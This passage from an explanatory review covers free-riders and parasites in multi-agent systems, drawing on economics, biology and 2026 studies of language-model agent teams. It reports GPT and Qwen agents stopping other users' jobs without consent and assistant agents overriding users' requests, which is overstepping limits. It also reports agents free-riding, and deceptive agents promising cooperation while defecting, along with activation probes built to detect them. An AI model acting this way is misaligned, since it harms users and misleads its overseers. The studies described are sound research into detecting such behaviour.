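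Other remedies did not work reliably. Having agents review each other's code made little difference, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not help either. A group chat helped Mythos Preview on the sepsis task but did not help Opus 4.6.

### Agents that work for different people

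The agents in these experiments all had a common goal. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different user, and the users had to share something. The researchers compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. They tested up to five models in four settings, and the results below are for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | What the users share | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team that can exchange messages |
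|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | A budget too small for all their jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the maximum | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | Value of merged code, as a share of the maximum | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |
| Personal assistants | A group meal, trip or reservation | A particular user's request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

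In the research setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not be the only reason. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

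Agents running on GPT and Qwen models went to the other extreme, stopping or cutting back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such takeovers usually produced more value overall than runs without them. Another AI model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

The personal assistants often overrode each other too. One user might ask for only a side dish, or for an early meal because of a medication schedule, and another agent would change the order. This happened in 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model. Many agents placed the order before reading their messages. The agent that placed it had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47–67% of the time. The final order honoured the request in 56–68% of cases when the agent had it in view, and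 in 19–36% when it did not.

A simple software check prevented many of these failures by blocking an order until the agent had read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed, 73% succeeded with this check, compared with 46% with no change. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order brought no real improvement, with a success rate of 47%.

At the clinic, teams often failed mainly for reasons other than missing information. Some patients' details were split across several calls, which different agents could receive. In 80% of these cases where an Opus 5 team failed to see the patient in time, one agent eventually knew everything relevant. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The teams' success rate rose from 71% to 95% when agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from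 any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. The coordinator had reached 84% without these instructions.

### Telling the causes apart

Since the same inactivity can have several causes, the best evidence comes from changing one condition and seeing whether the agent starts to contribute.

| Cause | Change that should restore the work | Does the agent gain from its inaction? |
|---|---|---|
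| Learned idleness | Reward each agent's own contribution during training | Yes, it earns reward without working |
| Self-interest | Pay the agent for helping | Yes, if withholding help really pays |
| Narrow obedience | Assign somebody the neglected job | No |
| Poor coordination | Supply the missing information or an agreed order of work | Usually not |

An agent that has learned to be idle is a free-rider but not necessarily a parasite. In the football example, A and B each get a full point for a goal, so B takes nothing from A. If they split the point instead, B would be a parasite because it would take half of A's reward while staying idle. In ReMA, both agents are the same model and receive the same reward, so neither gains at the other's expense. The user is worse off, because the two agents use more computing power than one and give worse answers.

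Self-interest is the most likely of the four to produce a parasite, though the experiments here do not contain a clear case. An agent that collects information from its teammates and sends none back is free-riding. But in the game by Yadav and colleagues, the teammates lost nothing by sending copies, so removing that agent would not have left them better off. It would be a parasite if answering its requests used up time they needed for their own tasks. An agent that stops another user's job harms that user, but the two are competitors by the with-and-without test, because the agent would have even more of the budget if the other users were absent.

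The coders that ignored missed sepsis cases gained nothing. The hospital saved $3,500 each time the program discharged a patient instead of treating them, but it had also asked for 95% of cases to be caught. A user may profit when another assistant fails to read a message in time, for example by paying less for a shared trip, but that does not show that the user's own agent caused the failure.

Even a successful remedy may not identify the cause, because many remedies change several things at once. Adding a lead in the research setting gives the team both an order of priority and somebody responsible for following it, so the lead's success does not show which was missing. The clinic provides better evidence. If an agent has every fact about an urgent patient and still fails to book an appointment, the cause is more likely to be how it understands its job than a lack of information.

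## What keeps free-riders and parasites in check

A group can fine free-riders, stop supplying them, or refuse to deal with them again. But someone first has to find out who failed to contribute, and both monitoring and responding use resources that could have gone into the shared good. Compartments, which protect self-copying molecules from parasites, work without anyone identifying the parasites, but they also cut agents off from most potential partners.

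### Paying to penalise a free-rider

*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) tested whether people would give up money to penalise free-riders. Groups of four played the game from the earlier example, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 tokens to every player for each token contributed. After seeing what the others had contributed, players could buy penalty points against them. Each point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. One point cost the buyer 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

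The 112 students played ten rounds with penalties and ten without, either in fixed groups or in groups that changed every round.

| Average contribution (of 20) | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Players punished larger shortfalls more heavily. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points and so lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Players need to see individual contributions to punish low ones, but in extra sessions where they saw each contribution and could not punish, they gave no more than players who saw only the total.

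In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with penalties than without them. Groups whose members stayed the same did better with penalties from the fourth round, and groups whose members changed did so only from the ninth, so a short-lived group might be better off without penalties. Self-interest doesn't explain why players paid to punish others, because they did so even when they knew they would never meet the same person again.

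The 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 players choose between a group with sanctions and a group without them in each of 30 rounds. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, reports that only 37% chose sanctions in the first round, and they earned 38.1 tokens on average, compared with 44.4 in the other group. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the group without them, and nearly everyone eventually moved to the group with sanctions. In 27% of these moves, the player went straight from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

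In a follow-up, penalties alone worked as well as penalties and rewards together, but cooperation decayed in groups with only rewards. Contributors expect rewards for as long as they contribute, whereas a credible threat of punishment rarely has to be carried out.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Most players in every laboratory chose sanctions by the last round. But in Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions did not earn significantly more than those without.

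### Who pays for enforcement

Enforcement is itself a shared good. Suppose a contributor spends 5 tokens on a penalty that persuades a free-rider to contribute all 20 tokens in the next round. In a group of four with a multiplier of 1.6, each of the three original contributors gains 8 tokens, but the one who punished nets only 3. Economists call contributors who leave enforcement to others second-order free-riders. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* describes how contributors who do not punish can displace those who do, until too few punishers remain to deter ordinary free-riders.

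The disadvantage of punishing can be small. In the last ten rounds of the 2006 experiment, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who did not, because there was little left to punish.

A group can also pay for enforcement in advance, as taxpayers pay for a police force. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, had groups of five play a game in which each player could contribute €0.50 to a pot that was then multiplied by 3.1. Before they knew whether anyone would free-ride, players could also pay €0.50 into a "police" fund. Each free-rider lost €1 for every player who paid into the fund. When the fund was the only form of punishment, few players paid into it.

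The researchers then extended the fine to contributors who had not paid into the fund. In groups that could also punish individually, a majority paid into the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared. But the players were stuck with lower earnings. If everyone contributes and nobody pays into the fund, each player earns €1.05 a round. If everyone also pays into the fund, each earns €0.55, and a player who stops paying alone saves €0.50 but loses €4 in fines. Traulsen and his co-authors deliberately made the fund expensive to see whether people would choose stability over higher earnings, so a cheaper fund would waste less.

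### Penalties aimed at contributors

People also punish those who contribute. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar four-player game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In some cities, players punished people who matched or exceeded their own contribution about as harshly as they punished free-riders.

Where this happened often, penalties did little to raise contributions. In Melbourne, average contributions were 4.9 tokens without penalties and 14.1 with them, but in Athens they were 6.4 without and 5.7 with. Penalties raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

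Revenge probably explains part of why players punished contributors. Players did not learn who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects, and players who had just received heavy penalties punished contributors more. Contributors were also punished more in countries with a weaker rule of law, though a correlation across 16 groups of students cannot show that the weaker rule of law was the cause.

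### Punishers placed by a designer

A designer who controls only some of the agents can make them enforce the rules. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1996) gives the hypothetical example of a warehouse where robots from several companies must put tools back after using them. One company saves time by programming its robot to leave tools out. The warehouse's designer cannot reprogram that robot, but can program some of the others to punish it.

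Agents meet in random pairs, with these payoffs:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that cooperates gets | 2 | −10 |
| Agent that defects gets | 10 | −5 |

Two agents that follow the rule get 2 each. A cheat gets 10 from an agent that merely follows the rule, which is a gain of 8. A punisher defects against the cheat, which then gets −5, a loss of 7. If the cheat is equally likely to meet any of c rule-followers and p punishers, cheating stops paying when

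7p > 8c, or p/c > 8/7

More than 53% of the agents it meets must therefore be punishers. Harsher penalties reduce this share. If each punisher could inflict a loss of 72 instead of 7, just over 10% would be enough.

The share of punishers needed also depends on the rule. Suppose each agent gets 0 instead of 2 when both cooperate. A rule that one agent defects and the other cooperates, with each equally likely to get either role, then produces the same total payoff as a rule that both cooperate. But by Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula, punishers need to make up only a third of the agents under the first rule, instead of two-thirds under the second, because only the agent assigned to cooperate can gain by breaking the first rule.

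Second-order free-riding, where agents leave punishment to others, is not a problem here. The designer has fixed the punishers' behaviour, and they do better by defecting against a known cheat anyway, losing 5 instead of 10. The designer mainly has to build agents that can detect violations. The calculation assumes that every punisher recognises the cheat, so a cheat that nobody recognises could take 10 from punishers as well. It also assumes that other designers know about the threat and respond to it rationally.

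### Cutting off a bad partner

An agent with several partners can support the good ones and neglect the rest. Soybeans do this with rhizobia, bacteria that live in nodules, which are small lumps on the plant's roots. The bacteria "fix" nitrogen, meaning they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. This takes energy they could use to reproduce, and many strains share one plant, so each strain could gain by leaving the work to others.

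Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, replaced the air around a normally cooperative strain of rhizobia with argon and oxygen, so that it had no nitrogen to fix. They did this with whole plants, half root systems and single nodules. The bacteria that fixed no nitrogen reproduced only half as well as the others, and the plants seemed to have reduced the bacteria's oxygen supply, as Milius reported in *Science News*. The comparisons within a single plant make it unlikely that a general shortage of nitrogen caused the difference.

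These bacteria could not have done better, so the plant's response doesn't distinguish a cheat from an unlucky partner. However, *Measured sanctions* (Kiers, Rousseau and Denison, 2006) found that soybeans punish rhizobia according to how much nitrogen they fix.

Withholding supply avoids second-order free-riding when the host keeps what it saves. But a legume responds to whole nodules, not to individual bacteria. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that nodules with more than one strain are common in wild-growing annual lupines, so a poor strain may escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a good one. Withholding supply also requires that the host can direct the benefit to particular partners. In the apple-harvesting game, for example, a host that stopped cleaning hurt the other hosts as well as the deceiver.

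### How BitTorrent rewards uploading

Users of Gnutella could download just as easily if they shared nothing. BitTorrent, another file-sharing system, made download speed depend on uploading. It splits a file into small pieces, which users trade while they are still downloading the rest. Each user's program follows roughly these steps:

1. It uploads to only a few users at a time, typically four or five.
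2. Every ten seconds or so, it ranks the other users by how fast they have been sending it data, and gives most of its upload places to the fastest.
3. It gives one place to a user picked at random, and picks again about every 30 seconds.
4. Once it has the whole file, it has nothing left to trade for, but it usually keeps uploading for a while.

The program uses only its own record of how much data it has received from each user, so it doesn't rely on anyone else's reports. The random place lets newcomers get their first pieces and helps the program find faster partners.

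The random upload place also helps free-riders. Suppose every program has five upload places and gives one of them to a user picked at random from 50 who are waiting. A free-rider connected to 50 programs will hold one random place at a time on average, which gives it a fifth of one user's upload speed. With 250 connections, it would hold five places and download about as fast as an ordinary user. In the mid-2000s, several research groups built programs that uploaded nothing and connected to far more users than normal. The programs still completed their downloads, sometimes about as quickly as honest users. Users who already had the whole file also uploaded to these programs, because they no longer expected anything in return.

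### New names and many names

A bad record does not hurt an agent that can switch to a new name. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick concluded that when new names are free, established members have to treat newcomers badly, because any newcomer may be a cheat who has come back.

The warehouse payoffs show why. A cheat gains 8 points by defecting once against a cooperator, then returns under a new name. To deter this, the group must make starting again at least 8 points worse than keeping a good name. Established members could, for example, defect the first time they meet any newcomer, who is expected to cooperate. The newcomer then gets −10 instead of 2, a loss of 12, which is more than the cheat gained. Honest newcomers lose the same 12 points, even if nobody ever cheats, because the threat works only if every newcomer is penalized.

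An entry fee has the same effect, but it can keep out honest people who cannot afford it. Friedman and Resnick also proposed that a trusted organisation issue each person one name that they could never replace and that would not reveal their identity.

One actor can also use many names at once, which John Douceur called a Sybil attack in 2002. With fifty false names, an actor can vouch for itself, outvote honest users, or collect fifty newcomers' allowances. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify names, a network can rule this out only under unrealistic conditions. It could require users to solve a difficult puzzle for every name at the same moment, but an actor with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest user could still pass as a thousand users.

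Both problems are worse for AI agents, because an operator can start new copies within seconds. Tying each agent to a registered person or company would keep a bad record attached to the operator after the agent is gone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that still need filling. A company that runs every agent in a system can assign the identities itself. On the open internet, no single authority governs all the agents, so a reputation system would need a register that many organisations trust. Without one, a new agent's clean record is very weak evidence about its operator.

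### Which checks AI agents have faced

Researchers have tested penalties between language-model agents, with mixed results. In the game with two groups, the agents running on o3-mini at high effort lost more to penalties than they gained from cooperating. Gupta and colleagues let agents who share a resource give up some of their own wealth to punish others. They first tested this with ten simple programs that followed fixed rules, and cooperation faded after they switched penalties off in round 15. They then used language-model agents, which decided whom to punish. Penalties and learning from successful peers could together produce cooperation in different models, but the agents also voted on a group rule each round, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the penalties.

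The evidence for reciprocity is better. Claude Opus 4.6 rarely cooperated with a partner that had just defected, and retaliation made lying unprofitable in the two-player game with messages.

The evidence on the other checks is indirect. Agents in simulated markets choose their own trading partners, but the experiments did not measure whether this drives out bad sellers. Buyers that nearly always accept the first offer would be poor at driving them out. Vaid's planted honest agents slowed the spread of cheating by warning other agents rather than punishing cheaters. The safety leads in AI teams could correct a colleague's code but imposed no penalty. Reputation depends on lasting names and protection against Sybil attacks, but both seem to be largely untested on language-model agents.

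### Why defences lapse

A defence uses resources even when there is nobody to catch. Suppose checking a delivery takes a buyer one minute and an unchecked fake wastes 50 minutes. Checking saves time only if more than 2% of deliveries are fake. Once checks push the share below 2%, each buyer saves time by stopping, and fakes become more common again. Parasites can therefore persist at a low level even when a reliable test exists. A faster test lowers that level. If a check took six seconds, buyers would keep checking until only 0.2% of deliveries were fake. Koonin and colleagues make the same kind of argument about self-copying molecules, where a fully protected host is at a disadvantage while there are no parasites.

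A group can maintain its defenses against free-riders by punishing members who neglect them, but it then has to keep paying for those defenses. The police fund in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues survived because players who stopped paying into it faced a fine. The fund took nearly half of what each player could have earned, even though few free-riders were left.

Punishers that a designer has built in will not stop on their own, but the designer may remove them after a long period with little cheating. If the threat of punishment has been deterring cheats, removing one punisher saves the resources it uses and changes nothing else at first. The punisher would therefore look like a parasite under the with-and-without test until cheating resumed.

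## Measuring what each agent contributes

The most direct way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove the agent and see how much worse the group does. Unlike the with-and-without test, this measure counts the group's whole result, including the agent's own share.

### Leave-one-out values and difference rewards

Let N be the whole team and v(S) the average result that a group S of its members achieves. The leave-one-out value of agent i is

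v(N) − v(N without i)

Suppose a task is worth 1 point, A and B can each solve it alone, and C does nothing. The team scores 1 with all three members and still scores 1 if any one of them is missing. All three therefore have a leave-one-out value of zero, so this measure can't distinguish the idle agent from two workers who can replace each other.

Difference rewards apply the same idea to training. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) defines the difference reward as the group's result minus the result without the agent's contribution. In a common version, a default action replaces the agent's own:

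difference reward = G(all actions) − G(all actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

G is the group's result. The second term does not depend on what the agent did, so any action that raises the agent's reward also raises the group's result. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from other agents' actions.

If the default is to do nothing, A, B and C all get zero again. In the football example, a difference reward would stop rewarding the weak player, B, for A's goals, but it would not teach B to shoot. While B is a beginner, it gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for shooting and zero for standing still.

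*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that the default action can be hard to choose. One solution is to average over the actions the agent usually takes. Another, from *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026), is to pick one of the agent's past actions at random. Both can help with training, but neither is suitable for judging whether an agent earns its share. An agent that always did the same useful job would score zero, because its default would be that job.

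### The Shapley value

To calculate a Shapley value, imagine that the members join the team one at a time in random order, and that each gets credit for the improvement it makes on joining. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With n agents, this is

φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of: |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S have joined before i. The example has six possible orders. A comes before B in three of them and earns the point each time, and B earns it in the other three. C never adds anything. A and B therefore get one half each, and C gets zero.

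The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has all four properties listed in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The credits add up to the team's result, interchangeable agents get equal credit, an agent that never adds anything gets none, and credits from separate tasks can be added together.

An agent that makes the team worse can get negative credit. In an example run from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), two members report the same correct finding and a third makes only wrong claims. A shared reward gives the third member as much as the others. Rewarding members for their own success counts the same finding twice, while Shapley credit splits the reward for it between the two members who reported it and deducts credit from the third for each wrong claim. More seriously, an agent trained on individual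 rewards more than doubled its score when working alone, but groups of such agents did worse than groups of untrained agents.

But the Shapley value can also give credit to an agent that did nothing. Suppose B works only when A is absent. Every group still gets the same result as before, so B still receives half the credit, even though it does nothing when the full team is present. B is a reserve, like the idle ants that took over when busy ones disappeared. Leave-one-out and Shapley values cannot distinguish a reserve from a second worker, because they are calculated only from each group's results, not from what each member did.

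### A reviewer who matters in one run out of twenty

Now suppose C reviews the work. A and B run on the same model, and in 5% of runs they make the same mistake, which C catches. Without C, the workers score 0.95 on average, whether one or both are present. With C and at least one worker, the group scores 1.

| Agent | Leave-one-out, C idle | Shapley, C idle | Leave-one-out, C reviews | Shapley, C reviews |
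|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.483 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.483 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.033 |

Leave-one-out now ranks the reviewer above both workers, since each worker still has a replacement and the reviewer does not.

After ten runs, there is a 60% chance that C has caught no mistakes and still looks like a free-rider. The number of runs needed to tell C from a free-rider depends on how we compare them.

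| Comparison | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Replay each run without C, with everything else identical | 59 runs and 59 replays |
| Separate runs, where the team succeeds 100% of the time with C and 95% without | About 150 with C and 150 without |
| Separate runs, where it succeeds 85% of the time with C and 80% without | About 900 with C and 900 without |

The first row gives a 95% chance of seeing C matter at least once, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The other two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Real teams are closer to the third row, because they also fail for reasons unrelated to the reviewer.

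Replays need far fewer runs because the real run and the hypothetical one share the same random events. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses this principle to train language-model agents. Correcting a single wrong answer shows that C is not idle, but a reviewer may also change right answers to wrong ones, so we would have to count those cases as well.

### Too many groups to test

Exact Shapley values require the result of every possible group, and n agents can form 2ⁿ groups, counting the empty one. Ten agents can form 1,024 groups, and twenty can form 1,048,576. Leave-one-out values for twenty agents require only 21 groups. Language models' results also vary from run to run, so each group has to attempt the task several times.

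Drawing some of the joining orders at random gives an estimate of the Shapley values with fewer runs. With 20 agents, each order takes 20 runs, so 100 orders take 2,000 runs. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders. In the three-agent example, A's credit in any one order is either 0 or 1, and the typical error is 0.05 after 100 orders. Reducing it to 0.005 would take 10,000 orders.

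*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls estimating every agent's credit computationally intractable. Instead, it calculates a worker's credit as the team's score with that worker minus its score without them, which brings back the problem with leave-one-out. The agent that plans the work receives a share of the workers' positive credits. If A and B were the workers, all three agents would get zero for this part of the reward, even though the team always succeeds.

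### How the others react to a missing agent

Removing a language-model agent also changes what its teammates read, and therefore what they do. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents send their findings to another agent that writes the final report. The effect of removing one agent's findings also depended on how well the writer handled an input unlike those it had seen before. Training on these measured effects gave slightly worse clinical scores than training on a shared reward.

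A smaller change is to keep the run as it was up to one message, replace that message, and let the team continue. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses this method for teams that cooperate through a shared written record. With four continuations, the method's ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 continuations, compared with 0.29 for a network trained to predict each message's value. However, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that changing the default replacement message or the model that continues the run also changes what is being measured.

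Restarting a run exactly can also be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. Restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

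The runs diverged because the saved states did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving it removed every divergence. The final grade never differed, so the flaw may not matter for overall success rates, but it matters for claims about why a particular run went wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such claims need either an actual rerun or a method validated against reruns, along with a measurement of how faithfully the rerun restores the original state.

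### Attribution from a single run

In July 2026, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a method that avoids reruns by following the content of one run from message to message. Their algorithm, SLIC, works as follows:

1. It takes the points that the final answer earned on a scoring rubric, such as 10 points for a correct diagnosis.
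2. A language model traces the content behind each point back through the messages. It decides whether each piece of content is new, copied from an earlier message, or derived from one.
3. The algorithm finds the smallest sets of agents whose work was enough to earn the point and combines them into a logical formula.
4. It calculates Shapley values from the formula.

Suppose agent A lists a patient's symptoms and B infers the diagnosis from A's list, while C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the patient's description. The formula for reaching the diagnosis is "(A and B) or C". C gets 6.67 of the 10 points, and A and B get 1.67 each.

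In the example with two workers, the formula is "A or B", so each gets half. If B stays idle while A works, the formula is just "A", and A gets all the credit. SLIC can therefore distinguish a second worker from a reserve, which an ordinary Shapley value cannot.

The method assumes that the model can identify the source of each relevant piece of content. It is guaranteed to match the ordinary Shapley value only if a group's result depends solely on which agents are in it, not on the order they work in or whether one agent's text obscures another's. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 50 medical questions under conditions designed to meet these requirements. Three agents worked on separate parts of each answer, and the researchers combined the parts afterwards.

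| Method | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values | Error, in rubric points | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| SLIC | 0.814 | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.1 | 54.8 |
| A model estimates the shares directly | 0.479 | 12.9 | 13.7 |

With three agents, SLIC used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation. With four, it used 93.3% fewer, but the correlation fell to 0.665. The main comparison excludes rubric items that the scoring model scored inconsistently.

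A second test used teams of five agents that depended on each other's work. The researchers planted moderate or severe errors in each agent's work and measured how far the score fell. SLIC's ranking of the agents had an average correlation of 0.87 with these drops. But the last agent in every team only passed the answer on, so it got zero on both measures, which made agreement easier.

The tracing seems fairly reliable. When the researchers removed the content that SLIC had identified as the source of a statement, the statement disappeared as predicted in 149 of 160 cases. Agent rankings from different tracing models correlated with the original ranking at 0.82 to 0.96.

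SLIC can still miss duplicated work. In one medical case, two agents recognised signs of leishmaniasis, but SLIC credited only the first. The rubric required naming the disease as a possibility, and the second agent had stated it as a definite diagnosis.

SLIC also measures how much an agent contributes, not how much damage it could do. In one team, the agent that formatted the final answer received little credit, but even small errors in its work could make the score collapse. SLIC reduces the number of calls per run, but not the number of runs needed to judge a reviewer that matters in only one run out of twenty.

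### Finding who caused a failure

A larger group of methods is designed to identify which agent, and which step, caused a team to fail. The target is usually the earliest step that, if done correctly, would have let the team succeed. This step is hard to find because mistakes spread. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly identifies two towns, the next agent misreads one of them, and the mistake carries through to the final answer. The paper's method checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. On 1,228 failed runs, it found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a model that read the whole log at once.

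*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compares its method with ten others on current models. The method starts from the final result, follows handoffs and repeated details back to earlier steps, and shows the model mainly those steps. The table gives some of the results for GLM-5.3-Flash on 184 shorter runs and 1,140 long runs averaging 156 steps.

| How the model examines the log | Right agent, shorter runs | Right step, shorter runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs | Tokens per long run |
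|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 61% | 10% | 38% | 1% | 52,300 |
| One step at a time | 47% | 30% | 31% | 8% | 367,800 |
| With patterns from past errors | 61% | 45% | 49% | 20% | 110,300 |
| CoLFA | 66% | 47% | 52% | 24% | 22,000 |

The models had the correct task answers for the shorter runs but not for the long ones, so length is not the only reason for the drop. With a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA's accuracy on the shorter runs rose only to 70% for identifying the agent at fault and stayed at 46% for identifying the step. Luo and colleagues did not test whether correcting the blamed step would have made the run succeed.

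Some high scores on such tests come from clues that have nothing to do with the failure. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then adding an error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that a simple word-based classifier, reading each step in isolation, identified the faulty step in all 311 runs from one of the dataset's agent systems. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, identified the faulty step in 59% of them.

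Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when they added harmless text after the error. The models had learned that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error. On another benchmark, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall, but GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the naturally occurring failures and the classifier found 20%. These results are a reason for caution about other trained models, such as *AgenTracer*, a small model that beat much larger ones by up to 18.18% on an earlier benchmark.

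There may also be no single agent at fault. If A and B both fail at a task that either could have solved, correcting either one would save the run, but under the definition only the first to go wrong is responsible. If the task needs both of them, correcting only one would not save the run, so neither has made the decisive error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that benchmarks that ignore this ambiguity have made language models look worse at attributing failures than they are.

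None of these methods is well suited to finding free-riders, because they select a step from the log, and an agent that writes nothing has no steps in the log.

### What the agent takes

An agent earns its share only if it adds more than it takes. Comparing the two requires a common unit, usually money. Suppose the team's owner receives $10 for the task, A and B each use $1 of computing time per run, and C, the reviewer that matters in 5% of runs, uses 40 cents.

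| Agent | Leave-one-out value minus running cost | Shapley value minus running cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | −$1.00 | $3.83 |
| B | −$1.00 | $3.83 |
| C | $0.10 | −$0.07 |

The two measures give different values for all three agents. If the owner is deciding only whether to keep C, the leave-one-out figure is the right one, because A and B will stay either way. C's Shapley value is lower because it averages over every joining order, including those in which C joins first and has nothing to review.

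Leave-one-out also correctly shows that the owner could save $1 by dropping either A or B. But the owner has to recalculate after each removal, because once A is gone, B is worth $9 after its running cost.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* proposes subtracting running costs before calculating Shapley values, then using those values to identify agents that consistently free-ride. In this example, the method would flag C, although the owner is 10 cents better off with C than without it.

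Adding an agent can also make the result worse. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested six pairings of different models and found that on most tasks the pair scored lower than its better model did alone. The owner then pays for two models and gets less than one would have produced, but the weaker model is a parasite only if it gains from taking part.

As in the football example, how the team divides its pay also matters. If an idle C takes an equal share of the $10, A and B are the hosts, since each receives $3.33 instead of $5. If the owner pays C separately, the owner is the host. If C receives nothing and uses no resources, its idleness harms nobody. A busy agent that adds $2 to the team's earnings but takes $3 does more harm than this unpaid C, because it leaves the others $1 worse off.

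## Spotting parasitic behaviour in messages, records and populations

Measuring an agent's contribution by rerunning the work without it can take hundreds of runs, and nobody can rerun a real market. Looking for signs of parasitism in what agents write, do and hand in usually takes less work, but harmless agents can show the same signs.

### Comparing words with deeds

An agent that lies about its plans sends messages that don't match its moves. In their repeated two-player game, Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured how much a message reduced uncertainty about the sender's next move, beyond what earlier moves already revealed. A message that always revealed a fifty-fifty choice would carry one bit of information. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried 0.50 and 0.49 bits, while those from deceptive agents carried only 0.02, because deceptive agents mostly promised to cooperate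 whether they were cooperating or defecting.

This measure needs only a log of messages and moves, but a low score does not prove deceit. An honest agent that cooperates in every round scores zero, because its next move was already certain. A liar that always does the opposite of what it promises could score as high as an honest agent whose moves vary, since its messages would still predict its moves, but counting broken promises would catch it.

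A broken promise could also be an accident, because the game switched 10% of moves at random. To tell betrayals from accidents, the researchers recorded the model's activations (the numbers that pass between the layers of its network) as each agent stated its move. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on these numbers and compared it with classifiers that used other information.

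| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 1.00 |
| Facts from the prompt, such as past moves | 0.76 |
| The agent's message | 0.65 |
| The agent's private written reasoning | 0.50 |

AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen betrayal than to a randomly chosen accident, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The probe's perfect score includes only 25 accidents in 1,261 rounds, so its true error rate on accidents could be as high as 11%. A bigger problem is that the probe was applied just before the agent wrote its move. At that point, an agent planning a betrayal was about to write "Defect", while one whose move was later switched was about to write "Cooperate". The probe may therefore have detected the choice of move rather than a plan to deceive, and a log of moves before the random switch would have separated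 the two cases just as well. Predicting a betrayal from activations while the agent was still writing its promise would be harder.

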